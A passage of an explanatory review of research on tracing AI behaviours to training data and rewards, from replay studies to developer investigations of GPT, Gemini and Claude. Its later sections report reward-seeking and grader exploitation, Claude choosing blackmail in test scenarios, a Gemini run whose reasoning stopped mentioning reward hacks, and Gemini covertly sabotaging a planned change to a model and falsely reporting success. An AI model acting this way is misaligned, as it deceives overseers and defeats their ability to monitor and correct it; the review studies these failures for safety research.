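Including the sampling effect made almost no difference, whereas in the bandit example the change in later data is the main effect. But PPO is designed to keep each policy update small, and replay works well when updates are small. Two rounds are also too few to show whether sampling effects build up over a long run. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the gap can grow with the number of rounds, and they say the sampling effect may be larger in other settings. All the correlations are weak, so the table doesn't show that either version is reliable for a single record.

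Their filtering method, RINSE, uses only the optimisation effect. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records, returns to the starting policy and retrains without the worst records. On average across six environments, it needed 42.8% fewer rollouts than standard training to reach the same performance. In Ant, its best average reward was 1,643, compared with 862 for Hu and colleagues' method and 734 for standard training. The extra computation made it slightly slower than standard training in Ant and 16% slower in FrozenLake. Retraining replays the rollouts that the original policy collected in those rounds, and the agent collects new data only afterwards.

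### Replaying a driving agent's mistakes

Replay can be exact for a simple enough agent. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained an agent to drive in the CARLA simulator using a table with a value for each combination of situation and action. Each experience updates one entry. They recorded every update, so they could leave some out and recompute the final table exactly.

The researchers called an experience bad if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. They then replayed each stage of training in three ways and tested the resulting agents from 40 starting positions.

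| What the agent learned from | Goals reached: loop | Pedestrian crossing | Full route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 40 | 34 | 33 |
| Log without bad experiences | 27 | 32 | 0 |
| Complete log, but without penalties for bad experiences | 9 | 10 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the results differed by at most two starts. On the full route, bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates. Irfan and colleagues didn't test removing the same number of ordinary experiences, so some of the damage may come from how much they removed rather than what it contained. The last row doesn't have this problem, because it keeps every experience. An agent that still learns from leaving the road, but without the penalty, can come to value the manoeuvre that took it there.

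Irfan and colleagues also explained single decisions. They chose 47 situations shortly before one of the altered agents failed and looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that made the original agent act differently. In 46 cases, removing a group or its penalties made the original agent choose the same action as the failing one. For 25 decisions, a single experience was enough. In one case, the agent preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead, by a margin of 6.14. In training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead in the same situation and left the road. Without that experience, it preferred to accelerate, by 1.49. When only the penalty was removed, it still preferred to brake, but only by 0.48. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the total change of 7.63.

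These are exact replay effects, but Irfan and colleagues point out that editing a log doesn't show what retraining would do. An agent that learned nothing from episode 435 might have tried the same manoeuvre again, left the road and learned the lesson a little later. Many of the agent's decisions on the full route were also nearly tied, which may explain why one experience could so often change its choice. For agents that use neural networks, researchers would have to rerun every update or estimate the effects, since each update can change the agent's behaviour in many situations at once.

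### Tracing robot failures to demonstrations

Robots that learn by imitation don't have this problem, because people supply the demonstrations before training. Removing one demonstration doesn't change the others, so replay and intervention give the same result. But a robot's success depends on a long series of actions, and it can still fail even if it predicts the demonstrators' actions accurately.

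In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) estimate how each demonstration affects a robot's chance of success. They run the trained robot several times and use influence functions to estimate how much a demonstration encouraged each action the robot took. They add up these influences within each run, reverse the sign of the total if the run failed, and average over all the runs. A demonstration that mostly encouraged the actions taken in failed runs gets a low score. The scores are noisy because a run may contain both good and bad actions, but in simulation the demonstrations' rankings settled after 25 to 100 runs.

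In one test, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. The trained robot succeeded only 44% of the time against that background, often because it pulled horizontally and knocked down the book on top. Agia and colleagues then filtered the demonstrations, which removed many horizontal pulls with a white background, and retrained the robot. It then succeeded 84% of the time. Another method, which looked for differences between successful and failed runs, seems to have identified the stacked book as the cause of failure. The stacked book was associated with failure, but the robot chose the wrong pull because of the bias in the demonstrations.

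In a second test, the robot had to push a recycling bin under a shelf. In two-thirds of the demonstrations, the demonstrator slid the bin into place, and in the rest, they picked it up and moved it first. Agia and colleagues changed the distribution of weight in the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original robot failed every time. Robots trained on data the method selected picked up the bin more often and succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Each success rate comes from only 25 runs, but the improvements are large, and retraining gives direct evidence that the mix of demonstrations caused the failures.

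### BehaviorTrace

Language models trained by reinforcement learning generate their own rollouts, and gradient methods may work less well on them. Nautiyal (2026) tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* using BehaviorTrace, an evaluation in which the researcher plants the behaviour and so knows its cause. This small study, by one independent researcher, used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and three random seeds.

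The planted behaviour was to write "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". Each of the three models first learned the link from 10 examples. It then went through 1,000 steps of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the answers that received this bonus. By the end of training, the three models produced "QZXBT" for 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

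Nautiyal had tested whether such answers cause the behaviour in an earlier, similar experiment, where the bonus was available throughout training. Removing the rewarded answers and retraining lowered the rate of "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect on any seed. This is good evidence that the rewarded answers cause the behaviour, although 15 points is only three test prompts. On one seed, the retrained model still produced "QZXBT" about 65% of the time, presumably because of the 10 initial examples.

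In the main experiment, Nautiyal ranked the training answers in several ways. For each ranking, the table shows what share of the top k answers had received the bonus, where k is the total number of answers that received it.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the behaviour | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Method similar to TRAK | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
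| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The first two methods do not look successful when compared with gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. The bonus created reward differences within groups, so steps in which answers earned it tended to have larger gradients.

The experiment could not show whether the methods pick out the right answers within a step, because Nautiyal recorded only one gradient per step and every answer in a step therefore got the same score. Among the early steps in which the model was learning, even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only 55% to 58%, compared with 43% to 47% by chance.

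A second experiment therefore used a separate gradient for each answer. Nautiyal generated new answers from a copy of each model saved at step 100, then compared answers to the same prompt with and without "QZXBT". The score was how often a method ranked the answer with "QZXBT" higher, where chance is 50%. On seed 2, fluency (the average log-probability of the answer's tokens) scored 72.4%, gradient size 72.1% and gradient similarity 66.9%. Fluency did well because 82% to 93% of the answers already contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the model.

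After Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the results depended on the seed.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 48.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient size | 72.6% | 52.4% | 73.7% |

When the seed 1 model generated another set of answers, the score for gradient similarity fell from 62.4% to 52.6%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Someone who ran the experiment once could have concluded either that the method works or that it doesn't. Nautiyal recommends using several seeds and several sets of answers, and comparing every method with gradient size and fluency.

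The second experiment also doesn't quite test attribution, because the model was never trained on the new answers. Ranking them shows whether a method can recognise the behaviour, not whether it can find the cause. A text search for "QZXBT" would have got every pair right. BehaviorTrace therefore supports the claim that apparent successes can be misleading more strongly than the claim that gradient methods can't work.

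One signal did appear on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone with a target gradient for the same tokens in places where the model had used them naturally. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When the target instead came from "QZXBT" placed artificially at the start of a reply, they were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The context of the target therefore matters, and scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole answers, in which the signal from a few important tokens is easily lost. But two gradients for the same token are likely to be somewhat similar anyway, and Nautiyal hasn't shown that this signal can identify the responsible answers.

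### When the reward is the better explanation

Some behaviours may not trace back to any particular group of rollouts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied *reward-seeking*, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

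Models don't always write down such reasoning, and they may distrust claims in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented articles and textbooks. They trained two copies of each model. One learned that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the other learned the reverse. If f is the coding style, then

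grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the leadership doesn't − rate of f when the leadership wants f and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority is important because a model that had only learned that graders like a style might use it because it assumed users liked it too, or because the documents kept mentioning it.

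They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap generally grew over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the corresponding gap stayed small. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at learning from the documents.

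The same belief affected the model's honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. A late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, much more than an early version's did.

To check their test, Højmark and colleagues measured models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading had a gap of 86 points for one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. Three other models had each learned to please one authority: the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three.

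If changing a model's beliefs changes its behaviour, that is causal evidence that the beliefs affect the behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking is weaker because it comes from one run, and it doesn't show which tasks or rewards were responsible. Any rollout in which attending to the grader increased the reward could have reinforced reward-seeking, so removing a few such rollouts might have little effect.

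*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads in GRPO. In each batch, the behaviour's log-weight grows by

κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage and κη is a constant for the training set-up. A behaviour in 2% of rollouts with an average advantage of 1 initially grows as fast as one in 20% of rollouts with an average advantage of 0.1. According to the report, this predicts changes during reinforcement learning better than the behaviour's initial frequency alone. The team compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, which is a less direct test than following individual behaviours.

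If the formula is roughly right, a behaviour spreads because of supervised fine-tuning and the reward together, so its spread can't be attributed to only one of them. Supervised fine-tuning largely determines how common the behaviour is at the start, and the reward determines its advantage. The formula multiplies these two quantities, so the behaviour doesn't grow if either is zero.

The mix of training environments may matter too. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, divided equally among its environments. A habit that works in only one environment can benefit from all 1,000 updates if that is the only environment, but from only 10 if there are 100. A strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out what the grader rewards, can benefit from all 1,000 in either case. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking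 dominant even if it is very rare at first.

The opposite happened in CoinRun, where more varied levels made the agent pursue the intended goal. The difference may be that moving the coin reduced the reward for running right, whereas adding environments with similar graders doesn't reduce the reward for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the mix of environments, so their results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it. A direct test would train copies of one model on narrow and varied sets of environments, with the same amount of computation and several seeds, and compare their grader gaps.

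## Investigations of released models

Usually only a model's developer can inspect its training data, rewards and saved checkpoints. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used this access to explain their models' behaviour. Their explanations combine associations and interventions with *inferences*, which are conclusions that fit the evidence but that no single experiment tested.

### OpenAI's goblins

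From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit mainly to a reward for adopting a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose.

The first clue came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Because a release changes many things at once, the timing of these increases doesn't show which change caused them.

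The habit grew again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. This association has several possible explanations. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness, which could produce some goblin mentions without any special training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk about fantasy games more than other users.

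OpenAI looked for a cause in training by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, so this is better evidence than the traffic figures. It is still an association, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The habit could spread whether the reward favoured the word itself or the playfulness that came with it.

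The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words. It doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured them, and OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. If there were 21, for example, the reward would have favoured creature words in 16. A reward with no preference would favour them in at least 16 about 1.3% of the time, which is not negligible if the researchers looked through many rewards for one that stood out. With several times as many datasets, chance would be a very poor explanation.

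The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the word also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion. One would expect this if training had raised the word's log-odds by a similar amount in every context, because this multiplies a rare word's probability by a similar factor everywhere. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to other conversations. This is reasonable, but a second reward that favoured playful answers in general could also have raised both rates.

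OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop in which answers that the model generates during reinforcement learning can later become examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a rewarded word may reappear as training text. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and more mentions than expected of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This shows that the loop could have operated, but it doesn't show how much the loop contributed to the behaviour.

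### What retiring the personality showed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This intervention changed how people used the model, not how OpenAI had trained it. If former Nerdy users had started seeing goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen to about 34% of their earlier level. A large drop was therefore likely whatever had caused the habit in training.

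GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding Nerdy traffic. The personality prompt therefore can't be necessary for the habit. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it. The model had started training before OpenAI identified the reward, so the increase could have come from the reward, from fine-tuning examples containing goblins, or from an unidentified cause.

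OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Making both changes together is a sensible way to get rid of goblins, but it makes the two causes harder to separate. Separating them would take four versions of the model, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and filtering or not filtering the data, preferably with several seeds of each.

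### Which stage of training shaped Gemini

In its June 2026 study of Gemini's safety-related traits, Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning on the Gemini data mixture. The researchers then compared them with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

The tests covered unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, ethical dilemmas and signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. In one test, the model worked as an agent in Gemini's command-line tool and had to speed up an algorithm, and an LLM judge checked whether it had cheated. Judges also looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. The fine-tuned models scored very similarly to the released ones across the tests.

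Stopping training after fine-tuning is an intervention on the training process, and it is good evidence that the later stages aren't necessary for Gemini to acquire these traits. But it doesn't rule out that those stages could also produce them. If fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are each enough to produce a trait, this intervention will make reinforcement learning look irrelevant, just as removing one of two interchangeable documents makes that document look irrelevant.

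Errors by the judges could also hide a difference. Google DeepMind warns that many of the cases flagged in the user prompts are probably false positives. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of responses and the other in 2%, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. The measured rates would be about 6% and 7%, so a twofold difference would look small.

Readers of the study asked how the models behaved before fine-tuning, and whether the fine-tuning used exactly the same data and settings as the released models. The first question matters because the main comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining. In Google DeepMind's later experiments, changing the teacher that wrote the fine-tuning answers removed blackmail and date confusion, which partly answers that question. But if an earlier model wrote some of the answers, as in OpenAI's feedback loop, a trait could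 have originated in that model's reinforcement learning.

Researchers can make a fuller comparison with an open model. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes tests of OLMo 3 7B at each training stage, using 43,960 queries that implicitly ask the model to choose between two values, such as luxury and sensitivity to trauma. The model's ranking of 265 values changed more during supervised fine-tuning and DPO than during reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning made the model safer, but DPO partly reversed this.

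The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because OLMo's version rewarded only answers that a program could verify. If so, which stage matters most depends on what the developer trains for at each one. One reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective. Google DeepMind doesn't extend its conclusion to other model families and says the conclusion may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

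### Anthropic's explanations of Claude

A stage of training can contain millions of examples, so developers also want to know which data within it caused a behaviour. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic reported one relatively specific source in 2025: certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

If a model repeats a made-up name that occurs in only one set of documents, it very likely learned the name from those documents, even if nobody has retrained the model without them. A tendency to blackmail is harder to trace because a great many texts could encourage it. Repeating facts from a story is also different from behaving like its villain, so the finding doesn't show that the fiction made Claude misaligned.

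In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used controlled training comparisons to investigate why Claude 4 chose blackmail in Anthropic's fictional scenario. They conclude that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat. They think that when Claude 4 had to act as an agent, it fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do.

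Kutasov and colleagues tested the gap most directly, by changing the format of the safety training. They took the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, gave it initial fine-tuning, and trained it with reinforcement learning on harmful requests. For some runs, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts but kept the users' requests the same. Misconduct in simulated agent tasks fell somewhat faster with these additions, even though the tools were never useful for answering. This result supports the idea that the old training was too narrow, but the tools and system prompts changed together, so either could explain the faster drop.

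Evidence for the second part of the explanation, the fallback to pretraining, is less direct. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the effects of safety training had come to depend partly on the model acting as the Claude character. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so departing from that character can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

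Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, then on general chat data. It misbehaved less than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar tests. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

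These results show that good stories can reduce blackmail. The researchers suspect that science fiction about hostile AI caused it, but the results don't establish this because the researchers added new text without removing any of the old. As with replacing a teacher's answers, the new text could have counteracted a tendency that came from somewhere else.

### A remedy may not reveal the cause

Kutasov and colleagues considered two other explanations: that Claude's behavioural training had rewarded misconduct, or that its training for other abilities had generalised badly. They rejected both, partly because the improvements from better documents and fine-tuning persisted through reinforcement learning. Even the model without the special documents became better behaved during this stage.

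That is reasonable evidence against a fault in the behavioural training, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the training. The test used only reinforcement-learning environments that targeted harmlessness, chosen because they were the most likely to reduce misconduct. If training on coding or other capability tasks had encouraged blackmail, this test would not have detected it.

The fine-tuning experiments have a similar limit. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of extra data, then measured its average rate of misconduct in three scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

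| Extra training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Claude faces a similar dilemma and behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with more ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

To get more ethical reasoning in the answers, the researchers generated them with an added instruction, such as to work openly and within the rules, then deleted the instruction before training. Claude avoided the misconduct in both kinds of data, so showing the right action was evidently not enough. The pattern was similar when they repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain it.

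The advice data reduced misconduct despite containing no agent tasks, but its effect depended heavily on the quality of the answers. As a final step, Claude reviewed each answer against the constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra data. This well-controlled intervention on the answers shows what kind of data improves Claude, but it doesn't establish that Claude 4's original training went wrong because it lacked such data.

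The preference model that scored answers in Claude's reinforcement learning may have done little to prevent blackmail, even if it didn't actively encourage it. When Kutasov and colleagues used the same model to select training answers, the results were worse than with an LLM judge. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in these situations.

Good results on the blackmail test can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Anthropic also changed other training data, environments and rewards for its newer models, so their improvement can't be credited to any one method from the experiments.

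### An accidental penalty at Google

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The mistake created something close to a natural experiment. The researchers knew what had gone wrong in training and could look for its effects, instead of starting with a behaviour and searching for the cause.

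The concern was *reward hacking*, where a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

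If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Of these, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. Use of the suspicious vocabulary fell much more than acknowledged hacks did, perhaps because the model described them briefly or in different words. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have thought hacking was becoming rarer.

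Google also did a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is considerably stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and it supports the conclusion that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning its hacks. It doesn't show that the penalty increased hacking itself, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote. Hacking might have become 26% more common even without the penalty, as the model got better at finding flaws.

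The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model. It was also a single run, like the o3 run in which reward-seeking increased, so other seeds might give different figures. Dragan and Popa still reasonably use it as a warning against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who investigate a model often rely on that reasoning, and this kind of training can make it less informative without making the model behave better.

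### What outsiders can't check

Most of these findings depend on private material. Outsiders can count mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but they can't rerun the Nerdy reward on the original training tasks or search GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Repeating an experiment on open models, as Arthur Conmy did with blackmail, can show that a mechanism is possible but can't confirm that it operated in Gemini or Claude.

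Developers also choose which investigations to publish, and a solved case makes a better article than an unsolved one. Mentions of goblins were unusually easy to investigate because a text search can find them. Many behaviours that matter more for safety are harder to measure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated AI company, where Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a research agent. Its team planned to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, and Gemini had objected. In one rollout, it secretly replaced the vectors needed for the procedure with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded.

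Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 rollouts. Lynch and colleagues examine its written reasoning and similar rollouts to work out whether it understood what it was doing, which is a separate question from what in its training led to the sabotage. Tracing the cause in training would also require more rollouts. With 11 cases in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 34% to 74%, so a change in training that reduced the rate by a third could easily go unnoticed. Ten other models never covertly sabotaged the work in 20 rollouts each, but the interval for each still extends to about 16%.

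The scenarios are also a selected sample, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted this scenario while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low failure rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail.

Searching for a cause after the event can mislead, because a large dataset will usually contain something that fits. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives the example of OLMo 3, which learned during DPO to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The training pair that an activation method ranked highest favoured compliance over refusal, which seems to explain the behaviour. But the lowest-ranked pair favoured refusal, and the ranking doesn't explain why pairs like that failed to prevent the behaviour. The many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data raise a similar question,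 since the data presumably also contained a great many answers that didn't mention them.

The study proposes predicting how a dataset will change a model before training on it. The researchers compared the average direction of each dataset with directions for different values, using activations, gradients or text embeddings. Predicted and actual changes were generally positively correlated. For a dataset of faulty code, activations gave a moderate correlation, while text embeddings failed because the prompts looked harmless. The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations were too simple. The correlations are hard to interpret because many values rise and fall together with a model's general tendency to refuse. A method that predicts only a change in refusal can therefore appear to predict dozens of separate changes.

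Developers could test their own explanations in the same way. If OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is right, a model trained from the start without the Nerdy reward or the filtered examples should mention goblins about as rarely as models did before the habit began. If OpenAI published that prediction before training the model and the count afterwards, outsiders could check part of the explanation without seeing private data.
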